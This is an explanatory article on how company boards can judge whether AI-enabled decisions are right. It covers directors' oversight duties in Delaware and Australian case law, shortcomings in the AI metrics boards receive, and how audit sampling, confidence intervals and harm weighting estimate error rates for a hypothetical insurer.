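# Board reporting on AI decision quality: human intervention, exceptions, pauses and unresolved high-risk issues

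## What is a board judging when AI takes part in decisions?

Board reporting on AI decision quality gives a company's directors the figures they need to judge whether the decisions the company makes with artificial intelligence (AI) are right. Companies use AI systems to approve loans, settle insurance claims, shortlist job applicants, prioritise patients and block suspicious transactions. Directors do not make these decisions and rarely see one, but they are accountable for them. Most of what they know comes from the managers whose work they are supposed to check.

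### Directors, managers and what passes between them

Shareholders elect a board of directors to direct a company on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and budgets, and decides how much risk the company may take. Management, meaning the chief executive and everyone under them, runs the business day to day. In a large company most directors are non-executive, so they hold no management job there. They meet a limited number of times a year and prepare by reading papers that managers write.

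Boards delegate much of their detailed work to committees of their own members. An audit committee typically oversees the financial statements, the controls behind them and the auditors. A risk committee oversees other risks in operations, technology and law, and checks whether the company is staying within its limits. Some companies merge the two. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, Middleton (2011) recorded that Centro, an Australian property group, had a combined audit and risk committee of three directors. It oversaw financial reports and controls, while the full board kept responsibility for regulatory compliance and risk management. When an AI system handles claims, one committee may oversee its effect on the accounts and another the legal exposure, and possibly neither checks whether the individual decisions are correct.

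Delaware company law governs many large American corporations. The National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains that the state's statute places the business under the board's direction and, on certain conditions, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and reports. It therefore matters who chooses what goes into those reports.

A board can get the wrong picture without anyone lying to it, if managers pass on good reports and withhold bad ones. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, illustrates this. Its products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people, and a shareholder sued. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), then Delaware's chief justice, set out the shareholder's allegations, which no court had yet tested. According to these, managers received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, but the minutes of that year's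 board meetings mention none of them. The minutes do show a manager telling directors in September that a recent outside audit of sanitation "went well", which may have been true.

### Three arrangements, and a hypothetical insurer

An AI-enabled decision is a decision about a person, a transaction or an operation that an AI system makes, recommends or materially shapes. The definition is wide on purpose. It leaves out a spelling checker that tidies a refusal letter, and it takes in a risk score that sends an application to the bottom of the pile. Within it, the person and the system can stand in three different relations:

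- AI advises. A person makes the decision and treats the system's output as one input among several, as when a radiologist reads a scan and then looks at the software's opinion.
- AI decides with human review. The system produces a decision and a person confirms or changes it before it takes effect.
- AI decides alone. The decision takes effect without anyone looking at the case.

The first two are much harder to tell apart in practice than on an organisation chart. If the radiologist always agrees with the software, the software is in effect deciding. If a reviewer has a minute per file, the review may add nothing. Some laws apply differently depending on whether the human has a real part in the decision.

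The worked numbers from here on are for a hypothetical insurer that handles 100,000 claims each quarter. Its AI system recommends paying 80,000 of them, and the company pays these automatically. The system recommends declining the other 20,000, and a human reviewer looks at each of these and either confirms the refusal or pays the claim. The company therefore uses two of the arrangements, because AI decides alone on 80% of claims and with human review on the other 20%.

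This design looks cautious about refusals, since a person sees each one before the customer does. But nobody looks at the 80,000 payments, so the reviewers can't stop a fraudulent or inflated claim that the system has approved. The company could truthfully tell its board either that "people review 100% of refusals" or that "people review 20% of decisions", but a director couldn't learn from either figure how many of the decisions were right.

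### What makes a decision good

Decision quality means how often decisions are right by a stated standard, weighted by the harm of each kind of error. For the insurer, a workable standard is what a competent claims handler would decide with the policy, the evidence on file and enough time. Measured against that, the company can make two kinds of mistake (leaving aside claims that it should pay in part). It can pay a claim that the policy does not cover, or decline one that it does. The average harm per decision is then:

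(wrong payments × harm of each + wrong declines × harm of each) ÷ 100,000

Choosing the two harm figures means deciding how many wrong payments are as bad as one wrong decline. A wrong payment costs the company money, but a wrong decline can leave a family unable to replace a ruined kitchen. That comparison is a value judgment, so it belongs with the board more than with the data-science team.

Managers often report model accuracy instead, which is the share of a model's outputs that are correct. Two models that each get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong are both 95% accurate, even if the first model's errors are all wrong payments and the second's are all wrong declines. If the company treats a wrong decline as five times as harmful as a wrong payment, the first model has done 50 units of harm and the second 250. Accuracy also covers only the model's output, while the customer is affected by the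 final decision. If reviewers correct 40 of the second model's 50 wrong declines and introduce no new errors, the model is still 95% accurate, but 99% of the final decisions are right. Reviewers can also make decisions worse by overturning correct recommendations.

A good outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was good. Suppose the insurer pays a large claim for a stolen van although the file contains no proof that the claimant owned it. Months later the papers turn up, and the claimant did own the van. Given the evidence in the file, a competent handler would still have asked for proof before paying, and an insurer that habitually doesn't ask will sooner or later pay somebody who never owned a van. A sound decision can also turn out badly, as when a lender makes a sound loan to a borrower who then falls ill and defaults. The board therefore has to judge a decision by what the company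 knew, or could readily have found out, when it decided.

A decision can comply with procedure and still be wrong. Suppose a reviewer opens a proposed refusal of an insurance claim, completes every field on the checklist and signs within the time limit. The system had applied the policy's flood exclusion, but the water came from a burst pipe. A check of the file for missed steps will find none, and the customer will go unpaid. To find such cases, the company needs qualified people to decide a sample of claims again from scratch.

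### The legal duty to oversee

Courts, by contrast, mostly examine how a board did its work, and they are reluctant to judge whether a business decision was good.

In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision by the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, about a health-care company indicted over its dealings with doctors. In *Marchand*, Strine restated the two ways directors can fail. They can completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. In practice, cases of the second kind are about warnings, or "red flags", that a board ignored. In both kinds, the shareholder has to show bad faith, which requires more than carelessness.

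Blue Bell was a case of the first kind. According to the shareholder, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to directors. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that managers briefed them on operations. Strine rejected this argument because those facts showed that managers were following routine rules, and he could not infer from them that the board had any system of its own. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's dismissal of the suit.

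Boeing's shareholders also got past this early stage in a suit over the board's oversight of safety. The suit ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements ever reached in a case of this kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), so no court decided after a trial whether the directors had failed.

Most claims fail much earlier. The judge in the original Caremark case called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law for a plaintiff, and the record since then supports him. Strine listed suits that courts had dismissed even though one company had paid $50 million in fines, another had lost billions on subprime mortgages, and customers of a third had died. He wrote that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or outside monitors.

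A second Boeing case shows how much such a system can help directors in court. In January 2024 a door plug with missing bolts blew out of a Boeing jet in flight, and shareholders sued again. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports that the complaint spent ninety-five pages on reports the board and its committees had received over three years, which the judge took as evidence that the directors had been doing their job. The board had even agreed to slow production to improve quality. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage, the directors must consciously ignore it, and it must relate closely to the harm that followed. Shareholders do sometimes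 meet this demanding standard. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a case about sexual misconduct at eXp World Holdings, in which the same court refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers had failed to respond in good faith to clear warnings.

Trials are rarer still. Blue Bell's directors finally had theirs in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first Caremark trial and thought a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had left the court with doubts about the company's reporting system. (Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points to an earlier one, over an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, which opened in July 2025.)

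If the hypothetical insurer's risk committee receives and discusses a report on the claims system every quarter, the board has probably met the first half of the duty, even if every figure in the report measures the wrong thing. Strine said explicitly that the court was not examining how effective a reporting system had been. Delaware law offers little help to a board choosing figures to show whether 100,000 decisions were right.

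In *Healey*, an Australian court explained in more detail how directors should read accounts. Centro's directors had approved accounts for 2007 that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The judge, Middleton, described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but held that they had all breached the duty of care. He wrote that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, but each must read and understand them, compare them with what he or she already knows of the company, and bring "a questioning mind". McIntosh (2011) notes in *For Directors, A Wake-Up Call from Down Under* that the company's outside auditors and its own staff had also missed the error. The court later decided that the embarrassment of the judgment was punishment enough. The ruling concerned financial statements, which directors are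 legally required to approve. No equivalent rule requires them to approve a quarterly report on AI, so *Healey* applies to such a report only by analogy.

In the more recent *ASIC v Bekier*, the Australian companies regulator (ASIC) sued former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment over money-laundering risks. It was the first Australian case against a board over its oversight of non-financial risk, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026). In March 2026, the court found that the former chief executive and the former general counsel had breached their duties, but it cleared all seven non-executive directors. ASIC concluded from the judgment that senior executives must escalate serious risks to the board (*Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026).

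### Rulings that concern AI

*Bekier* is also the closest a court has come to a statement on AI in the boardroom, but it concerns directors who use AI to digest their own papers. Justice Lee saw nothing wrong with that in itself, but he objected to directors doing it privately, without an agreed policy. He wrote that technology "cannot displace judgment" (quoted in Shadow AI Watch, 2026). The outcome did not depend on these remarks, so they do not bind later courts. The habit he described is common. In a 2025 survey of directors of US public companies, cited by the same site, half used generative AI to prepare for meetings, while 22% of boards had a formal AI policy. For those directors, AI further filters material that managers have already selected.

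*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) discusses *Bekier* alongside a smaller Australian dispute in which two directors asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist, and the two directors lost. Neely concedes that this is limited evidence and that neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a Caremark claim about AI risk, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported the same in June. The Delaware Court of Chancery did rule in 2026 on false claims about what a company's AI could do, but that was a fraud case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). In November, a shareholder suit in a California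 federal court accused Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about AI, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The suit is a complaint, not a ruling, and it concerns the creative works, images and voiceprints on which Google trained its models rather than whether an AI system was right to refuse somebody's claim.

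## What do boards receive now, and why does it fall short?

The law gives boards little help in choosing figures about AI, so managers mostly choose them. Their reports tend to fail in one of two ways. Some promote adoption, with figures on how many staff use AI, how many projects are running and how much faster the work goes. Others contain so much detail that directors can't find what matters. Either kind of report can leave directors with no idea how many customers the company's AI wrongly turned down.

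An adoption metric measures how much AI a company uses, for example by counting active users, licences or projects. One such metric for the hypothetical insurer is its automation rate, which is 80% because its AI system pays 80,000 of the 100,000 quarterly claims alone. Suppose managers loosen the system's settings so that it pays 85,000. The automation rate rises to 85%, and costs fall because reviewers have 5,000 fewer files to read. But the system used to recommend declining those 5,000 claims, so they probably include a higher proportion of bad claims than the rest. If reviewers would rightly have refused 1,000 of them, the insurer now makes 1,000 extra wrong payments a quarter, and the board sees only that automation has gone up.

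### An Australian regulator looks at boards and AI

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined how some of the largest banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises were using AI. Many companies in these industries were already testing or introducing AI for claims, loan applications and fraud. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) wrote that boards were very interested in what AI could do for productivity and customers, but that many still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers about its risks. It added that boards relied too heavily on presentations and summaries from AI vendors and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

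A vendor can show the insurer's directors how its claims system performed in tests or at other companies. It usually can't tell them how the insurer's own reviewers treat the system's recommendations, or whether the system handles this year's claims as well as last year's. Companies would often have struggled to answer the second question themselves. APRA found weak controls over monitoring after deployment, and few companies had continuous checks that would promptly catch a model getting worse. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine AI. Directors who asked managers for their own evidence might therefore have received very little.

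APRA examined the companies directly, whereas a survey depends on what directors know and are willing to say. But in its letter, APRA does not state how many companies it examined, and it describes its findings with words like "many" and "few" instead of numbers. It also chose large companies, which can afford better monitoring than most. When it announced the letter, APRA said it expected significant improvement but was not proposing additional requirements for now.

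### What directors say they get

For *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), the accounting firm Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, asked company secretaries and in-house lawyers at public companies what their boards regularly received about AI. People in these roles usually help to assemble board papers. Of the 50 who answered, 88% named updates on AI strategy and 56% named AI risks. Only 18% named an inventory of the AI in use, and only 8%, or four companies, named performance, such as progress against financial and operational goals.

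None of the survey's answer options mentioned whether AI-enabled decisions were right. If a board did receive a figure for this, its secretary would have had to tick "performance" or "other". The survey therefore can't show how many boards receive one, but it suggests that few do.

Directors, too, have a low opinion of what they receive. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that only 18% of directors rate the metrics they receive linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance as good or excellent. The figure is 25% for information on AI investment and its returns, and 31% for workforce readiness. These figures come from PwC's annual survey of corporate directors, which was still forthcoming at the time, and PwC did not state the sample size. Ratings also depend on what directors hope to see, and a director who wants to hear that AI is going well may be content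 with a page of adoption figures.

Baig, Dave and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The AI reckoning*, an article for the consulting firm McKinsey, that only about 15% of boards currently receive AI-related metrics. They cite the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), which covered directors of privately held companies. The matching figure in that survey is the 15.38% of 65 respondents, or ten people, who said their boards had "established metrics for management reporting". Establishing metrics is different from receiving them, because a board can ask for metrics and never get them, or get metrics that managers picked without being asked.

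NACD offered directors of listed companies the same answer in its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), and a smaller share chose it (6.16% of 146 respondents, or nine people). Across the two surveys, 19 of 211 respondents (9%) chose it. In both surveys, about 62% said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, so most of these boards were discussing AI without having settled which figures they wanted to see. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide that NACD publishes for directors, warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms. A board comes close to this when it leaves the choice of metrics to management.

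Baig and colleagues also wrote in the McKinsey article that nearly one in three directors say AI is not on their board's agenda. This figure is better supported, because 31% of 695 respondents in Deloitte's *Governance of AI* said the same in early 2025. All of these surveys except PwC's are more than a year old, so boards may well be getting more now. However, the low 2026 ratings in PwC's survey suggest that any additions have not satisfied many directors.

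### Usage is a poor guide to results

PwC advises boards not to rely solely on counts of sessions, users or tokens (the pieces of text by which vendors commonly measure and price AI), because high counts may reflect experimentation or misuse. The counts also depend heavily on how use is defined. In PwC's 2025 survey of workers around the world, 54% had used AI in the past twelve months, but only 14% used generative AI at work every day. A manager could accurately report figures that make the same workforce's AI use look either high or low.

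Growth in AI use also doesn't reliably improve results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In a PwC survey of chief executives, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. Part of this may be delay, since a company that rolled out agents in the spring might not see the benefit until the next year's accounts. But a board that had seen only the figure for scaling agents would have thought the benefit had already arrived.

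Software development is a more specific example of the gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Somebody still has to decide which code is worth keeping and get it into a product that people want, and AI had evidently not sped up that whole process as much as it had sped up coding.

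Time saved has the same weakness. In *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, an edited panel discussion, McKinsey partner Rich Isenberg said that if every software developer saved 30 minutes a day and spent the time walking the dog, no money would reach the bottom line.

Profit shows whether an AI investment pays, but it can be as misleading as usage about whether decisions are right. The insurer saves money each time it wrongly declines a claim and the customer gives up. If its AI system began to decline more valid claims and reviewers approved those decisions, the cost of claims and the cost of handling them might both fall. The company would still look efficient on usage, and the AI programme would show an excellent return, at least until complaints and lawsuits raised costs.

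Even careful advice to boards tends to leave out whether AI decisions were right. Some of PwC's thirteen illustrative metrics are useful, such as the share of serious AI incidents that the company dealt with on time, but none counts correct decisions. The closest is the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and get an independent assessment, which, like model accuracy, covers the system and not the final decisions. Sandlin and colleagues propose four indicators for AI risk: the number of outside AI tools in use, the number of unsanctioned tools found in audits, total spending on outside AI, and the share of that spending that goes to the top three vendors. These are all worth knowing, but an insurer could report them without rechecking any of its claim decisions.

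### What adoption figures are good for

Directors still need adoption figures to see how exposed the company is. If 1% of decisions are wrong, an AI system that handles 1,000 claims produces ten wrong decisions, and one that handles 100,000 produces 1,000. A board that knows the error rate but not the volume can't tell these two cases apart. Boards also need to know where the company uses AI, and many apparently don't. Deloitte found that few boards regularly receive an AI inventory, and Sandlin and colleagues report that only 21% of boards had audited where their company used AI. APRA expects the companies it supervises to keep an inventory of AI tools and what they use them for.

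Adoption figures also show whether anyone uses what the company has paid for. If the insurer buys 2,000 licences and 150 people log in, the directors can see that something has gone wrong without a study of decision quality. A sudden fall in use can be informative too, because staff who stop trusting a system often abandon it before anyone reports its faults.

PwC makes a stronger claim for one input, AI spending. It compared companies in the S&P 500 between 2022 and 2025, excluding those that build the foundations of AI, such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those that invested less fell 2% short of it. This is an association, and causation could easily run the other way, since companies that are already doing well have more money to spend on AI. PwC also advises companies on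 AI, so it has an interest in the result. At most, the comparison suggests that directors should monitor AI investment, but it doesn't show whether any particular loan or claim was decided correctly.

The insurer can therefore reasonably report how many claims its AI system handled, how many it paid without human review and how many it sent to reviewers. But directors are mistaken if they take a rise in those numbers as evidence that the system is working well.

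### Seven financial companies and their board papers

The most detailed evidence on overlong reports is older and does not concern AI. It comes from ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report*, published in October 2019. In 2018, during a royal commission (a public inquiry) into misconduct in Australian finance, the government funded ASIC to study how large companies governed themselves in practice. ASIC chose seven: the country's four biggest banks, the insurer IAG, and the wealth managers AMP and IOOF. It used its legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents and interviewed 60 directors and executives.

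Non-financial risk covers failures of processes and systems, breaches of law and improper conduct, and ASIC concentrated on breaches of law. Wrong decisions by an AI system would mostly count as non-financial risk too. But ASIC studied seven very large companies from one sector in one country, at a time of scandal, and the papers date from 2017 and 2018, before today's AI systems. Research that ASIC commissioned on Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany found the same complaint about lengthy, unfocused reporting, though it drew on public information rather than internal papers.

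A board pack is the set of papers that directors receive before a meeting. Across the seven companies, the packs for board risk committees averaged 293 pages and ranged from 137 to 703. At two minutes a page, a director would need almost ten hours to read the average pack and over 23 to read the longest. The committees met between four and twelve times a year, and one met for a total of only about ten hours a year.

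One chair, who had been trying to shorten the papers, told ASIC that directors had recently received 900 pages for all their board and committee meetings combined, and that 130 pages could have explained the issues. Nobody seems to have tested that estimate by writing the shorter version. ASIC objected only to unnecessary length and doubted that a page limit would solve the problem.

ASIC wrote that it was unclear whether the main purpose of board packs was to inform directors or to spare the people writing them from deciding what to leave out. Managers have a reason to include too much, because one who omits something that later turns out to matter will have to explain why, while few people ever have to explain an unnecessary appendix. Long papers may also help directors in court, as the reports to Boeing's board did in the second suit. AI makes it even easier to add pages, because a running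 system continuously produces telemetry (technical measurements such as response times and error logs), and managers can include as much of it as they like.

Bad news was also hard to find within the reports. One chief risk officer's report had fixed headings and mainly covered the risks rated green first, so directors only later reached the risks that were over their limits. Other companies put key information in appendices. An interviewee thought that having the whole board at risk committee meetings made this worse, because "the better the audience, the better the news". If the insurer laid out its report this way, it would open with system uptime and payment speed, and the wrongly declined claims would appear near the back, where directors might not reach them.

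These boards did receive some bad news, but often little happened as a result. Each had approved a risk appetite statement, which set out how much of a given risk it would accept and usually included measures to show when the company exceeded that limit. At one company, a non-financial risk stayed outside the board's appetite for 30 consecutive months, and another moved in and out of it over the same length of time. In September 2018, 62% of that company's measures of non-financial risk were over the limit or approaching it, compared with 6% of its financial ones. ASIC thought this suggested that the board had tacitly accepted the breach. Many companies said repairs would take time, and several had trouble finding people with the right expertise. Those may be good reasons for slow repairs, but they don't explain why a board would keep a limit it wasn't enforcing.

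ASIC also checked the minutes of risk committee meetings for signs that directors had challenged management, such as asking questions, demanding more work or rejecting a proposal. It found them in 29% of the items that needed a decision and 32% of those that did not. The true figures could be higher, because the minutes were brief and may not have recorded every question. In the speech presenting the findings, *Launch of ASIC’s report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk*, ASIC's then chair, Shipton (2019), noted that the meeting papers were dense while the minutes were sparse. The minutes also recorded more challenge on non-financial matters than on financial ones, so directors had not simply lost interest in non-financial matters. ASIC did not compare boards that had short packs with boards that had long ones, so its study can't show that long packs kept directors from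 pushing harder.

Many of the measures in the packs were poor, so cutting the packs to 130 pages would not have been enough. One company had 88 metrics for financial risks and 14 for non-financial ones. Another said it had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches" of the rules, but it had a metric only for material breaches, so its directors couldn't tell whether any were deliberate or systemic. At two companies, ASIC met board members who could not explain the metrics for their own compliance risk appetite, or who understood some of them differently from one another. At another company, the chief risk officer doubted the accuracy of a metric for compliance with internal controls and expected the company to abandon it. When ASIC separately asked the chair of the risk committee about the same metric, the chair defended it and gave no hint of a plan to drop it.

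## How can a board find out whether the decisions are right?

The figures that boards usually receive don't show how often the company's AI-enabled decisions are wrong. To find out, the company has to draw a random audit sample of decisions and have qualified people decide each case again without seeing the AI's answer. The share of cases they decide differently is an estimate of the error rate.

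The US government has done something similar with health insurers. More than half of the members of Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, now get their cover from private insurers under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, had experts re-examine 430 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Of these, 247 were denials of prior authorization and 183 were refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The study did not separate decisions by people from decisions by software, but a company can check an AI system in the same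 way.

### Setting up the audit

The company first has to write down what counts as a right decision. The hypothetical insurer measures its decisions against those of a competent claims handler. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) used Medicare's coverage rules, and even that standard was open to dispute. One insurer had denied a chest scan because its own criteria required an X-ray first. OIG's physicians judged the scan necessary, and Medicare's rules did not require an X-ray, so OIG counted the denial as one that should not have happened. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, lets insurers add their own criteria if these are based on evidence and do not contradict Medicare's rules. OIG could not tell whether CMS would have objected.

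The standard also has to cover missing paperwork. CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services* puts the improper payment rate for inpatient stays in skilled nursing facilities at 17.9% under original Medicare, the version the government runs itself. These facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy. Insufficient documentation accounted for 75.5% of the improper payments, and without it the rate would be about 4%. Many of those patients may well have needed the care. The hypothetical insurer's standard is just as strict about missing proof, as in the stolen van example.

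The wording of the question also matters. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes asking people whether a fact is present from asking them whether somebody broke a rule, and warns against treating the answers as interchangeable. If the insurer wants to know whether it should have paid, it should ask its handlers that, rather than whether the damage involved water from outside the house.

If managers pick the files to review, or auditors look only at cases that caused trouble, the error rate in that sample can't be applied to the rest. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggested that CMS auditors concentrate on types of care with a history of wrongful denials. That is a sensible way to find errors, but it can't produce an overall error rate.

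The insurer draws 400 of the 20,000 claims that its AI system recommended declining and, separately, 400 of the 80,000 that it paid. A single draw of 800 from all claims would contain only about 160 declines, too few for a precise estimate. But the insurer can't simply add the two results together, because declines make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the claims. The government study also sampled groups at different rates. It took 50 authorization denials from the two insurers that had issued the most and 120 from the nine that had issued the fewest. Each file in the first group represented about 104 denials and each file in the second about 21, so the analysts weighted the results.

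Then qualified people decide the cases. They should not see the AI's recommendation or what the company's reviewer did with it, because people who have seen an answer may lean towards it. The insurer can also shuffle the 800 files together so that a handler doesn't know whether a file is a payment or a decline. The government's experts, however, knew that every case was a denial and could see the insurer's reasons. If those reasons swayed them, the study missed some wrongful denials.

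It may have missed other wrong denials because of how it used its physicians. When a physician thought a treatment was medically necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the denial counted as wrong. When a physician thought it was unnecessary, the denial normally stood without a panel, so patients lacked the protection from a single over-strict physician that insurers had from an over-generous one.

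### From 40 wrong files to an error rate

Suppose the handlers find that 40 of the 400 sampled decline recommendations are wrong, which is 10%. Another 400 files would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the insurer should report a range with it. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and n is the number of files. With p = 0.10 and n = 400, the margin of error is 0.029, so the interval runs from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 of the 20,000 decline recommendations. If the insurer drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate it would find by rechecking all 20,000.

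The width of the interval depends mainly on how many files the handlers check and hardly at all on how many claims the company receives. A small insurer therefore needs nearly as large a sample as a big one. Because n is under a square root, the insurer would have to check four times as many files to halve the width, for example 1,600 instead of 400.

Of the 400 sampled payments, 8 (2%) are wrong, which suggests about 1,600 wrong payments among all 80,000. The formula gives an interval of 0.6% to 3.4%, but it is unreliable when a sample contains so few errors. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives about 1.0% to 3.9%, or roughly 800 to 3,100 wrong payments. The HHS Office of Inspector General study also has a lopsided interval, from 8.9% to 19.3%, around its estimate that 13.3% of authorization denials met Medicare's rules.

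Taking the single best estimates, the insurer's quarter looks like this:

| | Claim was valid | Claim was not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended paying | 78,400 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| AI recommended declining | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 80,400 | 19,600 | 100,000 |

The system was wrong about 3,600 claims, so its overall accuracy is 96.4%, but one decline in ten is wrong. Accuracy looks high partly because most claims are valid and easy to approve. A system that recommended paying every claim would be 80.4% accurate.

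Managers can also make the same 2,000 wrong declines look large or small by choosing what to divide them by. They are 10% of all declines, 2.5% of all valid claims and 2% of all claims. Each of these is correct, and a manager who wanted to reassure the board could truthfully say that the system approves 97.5% of valid claims. A director who has the four numbers in the middle of the table can work out any of these percentages. (They describe the system's recommendations. Human reviewers may correct some of the 2,000 before the customer hears anything.)

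The last step is to weight the errors by harm. If the board treats a wrong decline as five times as harmful as a wrong payment, the 2,000 wrong declines count as 10,000 units of harm and the 1,600 wrong payments count as 1,600. Wrong declines then account for 86% of the harm, although declines are a fifth of the recommendations.

Weighting errors by harm can reverse a board's decision about a change to the system. Suppose the data-science team proposes new settings that would halve wrong payments to 800 but raise wrong declines to 2,400. Total errors would fall from 3,600 to 3,200 and accuracy would rise to 96.8%, so a board that tracked only accuracy would approve the new settings. But harm would rise from 11,600 units to 12,800.

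Giving every wrong decline the same weight is still crude, because a claim for a lost phone then counts as much as one for a ruined kitchen. The handlers can record the amount at stake in each file they check, and the insurer can draw a separate sample of its largest claims, because a random sample of 400 might include almost none of them.

### Why the right answer is hard to know

An audit sample gives the board an answer within weeks, because the handlers judge each decision on the evidence the company had when it made it. Waiting to see how decisions turn out would cost less, but the results often come too late. A borrower may default two years after the lender approved the loan, and by then the lender may have replaced the model that approved it.

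Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have done so. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates it with bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released the defendant. A model that is too strict can therefore look excellent. A 3% default rate among a lender's borrowers, for example, doesn't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

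Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution to this problem, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since most of their outcomes are known. The analyst then removes the people whom the model rates as riskiest until the share released matches that of a stricter judge, and compares how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar mixes of cases, and it can't help with defendants whom even the lenient judges kept in jail. Methods have improved since, but *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) still describes selective labels as the core difficulty, because the data come from the decision process that the analyst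 wants to improve.

A lender could also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This gives direct evidence, at the cost of some bad loans. A hospital could hardly do the same with treatments it believes to be dangerous. The hypothetical insurer is in a better position than either, because a handler can usually tell from the policy and the evidence on file whether a burst pipe is covered.

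But handlers disagree about some claims. Suppose two of them independently decide each of the 400 sampled declines. Both would pay 28 of the claims and decline 348. A senior handler settles the other 24 and would pay 12 of them, which brings the total to the 40 errors. If the insurer counted only the 28 claims that both handlers would pay, the error rate would be 7%. If it counted every claim that either would pay, the rate would be 13%. In this example, disagreement adds about as much uncertainty as sampling did, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

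The insurer should therefore report how often the handlers agreed, and it should do so with care. They gave the same answer on 376 of 400 files, or 94%, which sounds impressive. But each handler would pay 10% of the claims and decline 90%, and two people who gave answers at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

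(94 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The handlers clearly share a standard, but they apply it differently to many important claims. They agree on only 28 of the 52 claims that at least one of them would pay.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that decisions are right either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency (2018)* proposes teaching models from cases on which experts consistently agree, when that agreement is believed to come from expertise, but it acknowledges that consistent decisions may not be correct. For example, two handlers who learned the flood exclusion from the same mistaken manual will agree and both be wrong.

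### Who bears the errors

The overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group of customers is high. Suppose 40 of the 400 sampled declines came from people who made their claim in a second language, and 11 of these were wrong. The group's error rate is 27.5%, compared with 8% for everybody else, but the overall rate is only 10%. Because the group has only 40 files, the interval for its error rate is wide, from about 14% to 41%. Even the lower end is above the rate for other customers, so the insurer has good reason to draw a larger sample from this group. It would need about 400 of the group's files to estimate the error rate to within four or five percentage points.

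The government study, for example, found too few wrongful denials in each part of its sample to estimate how common each cause was among all denials, or which types of care were most affected. A board that wants error rates for particular groups has to say so before the company draws the sample.

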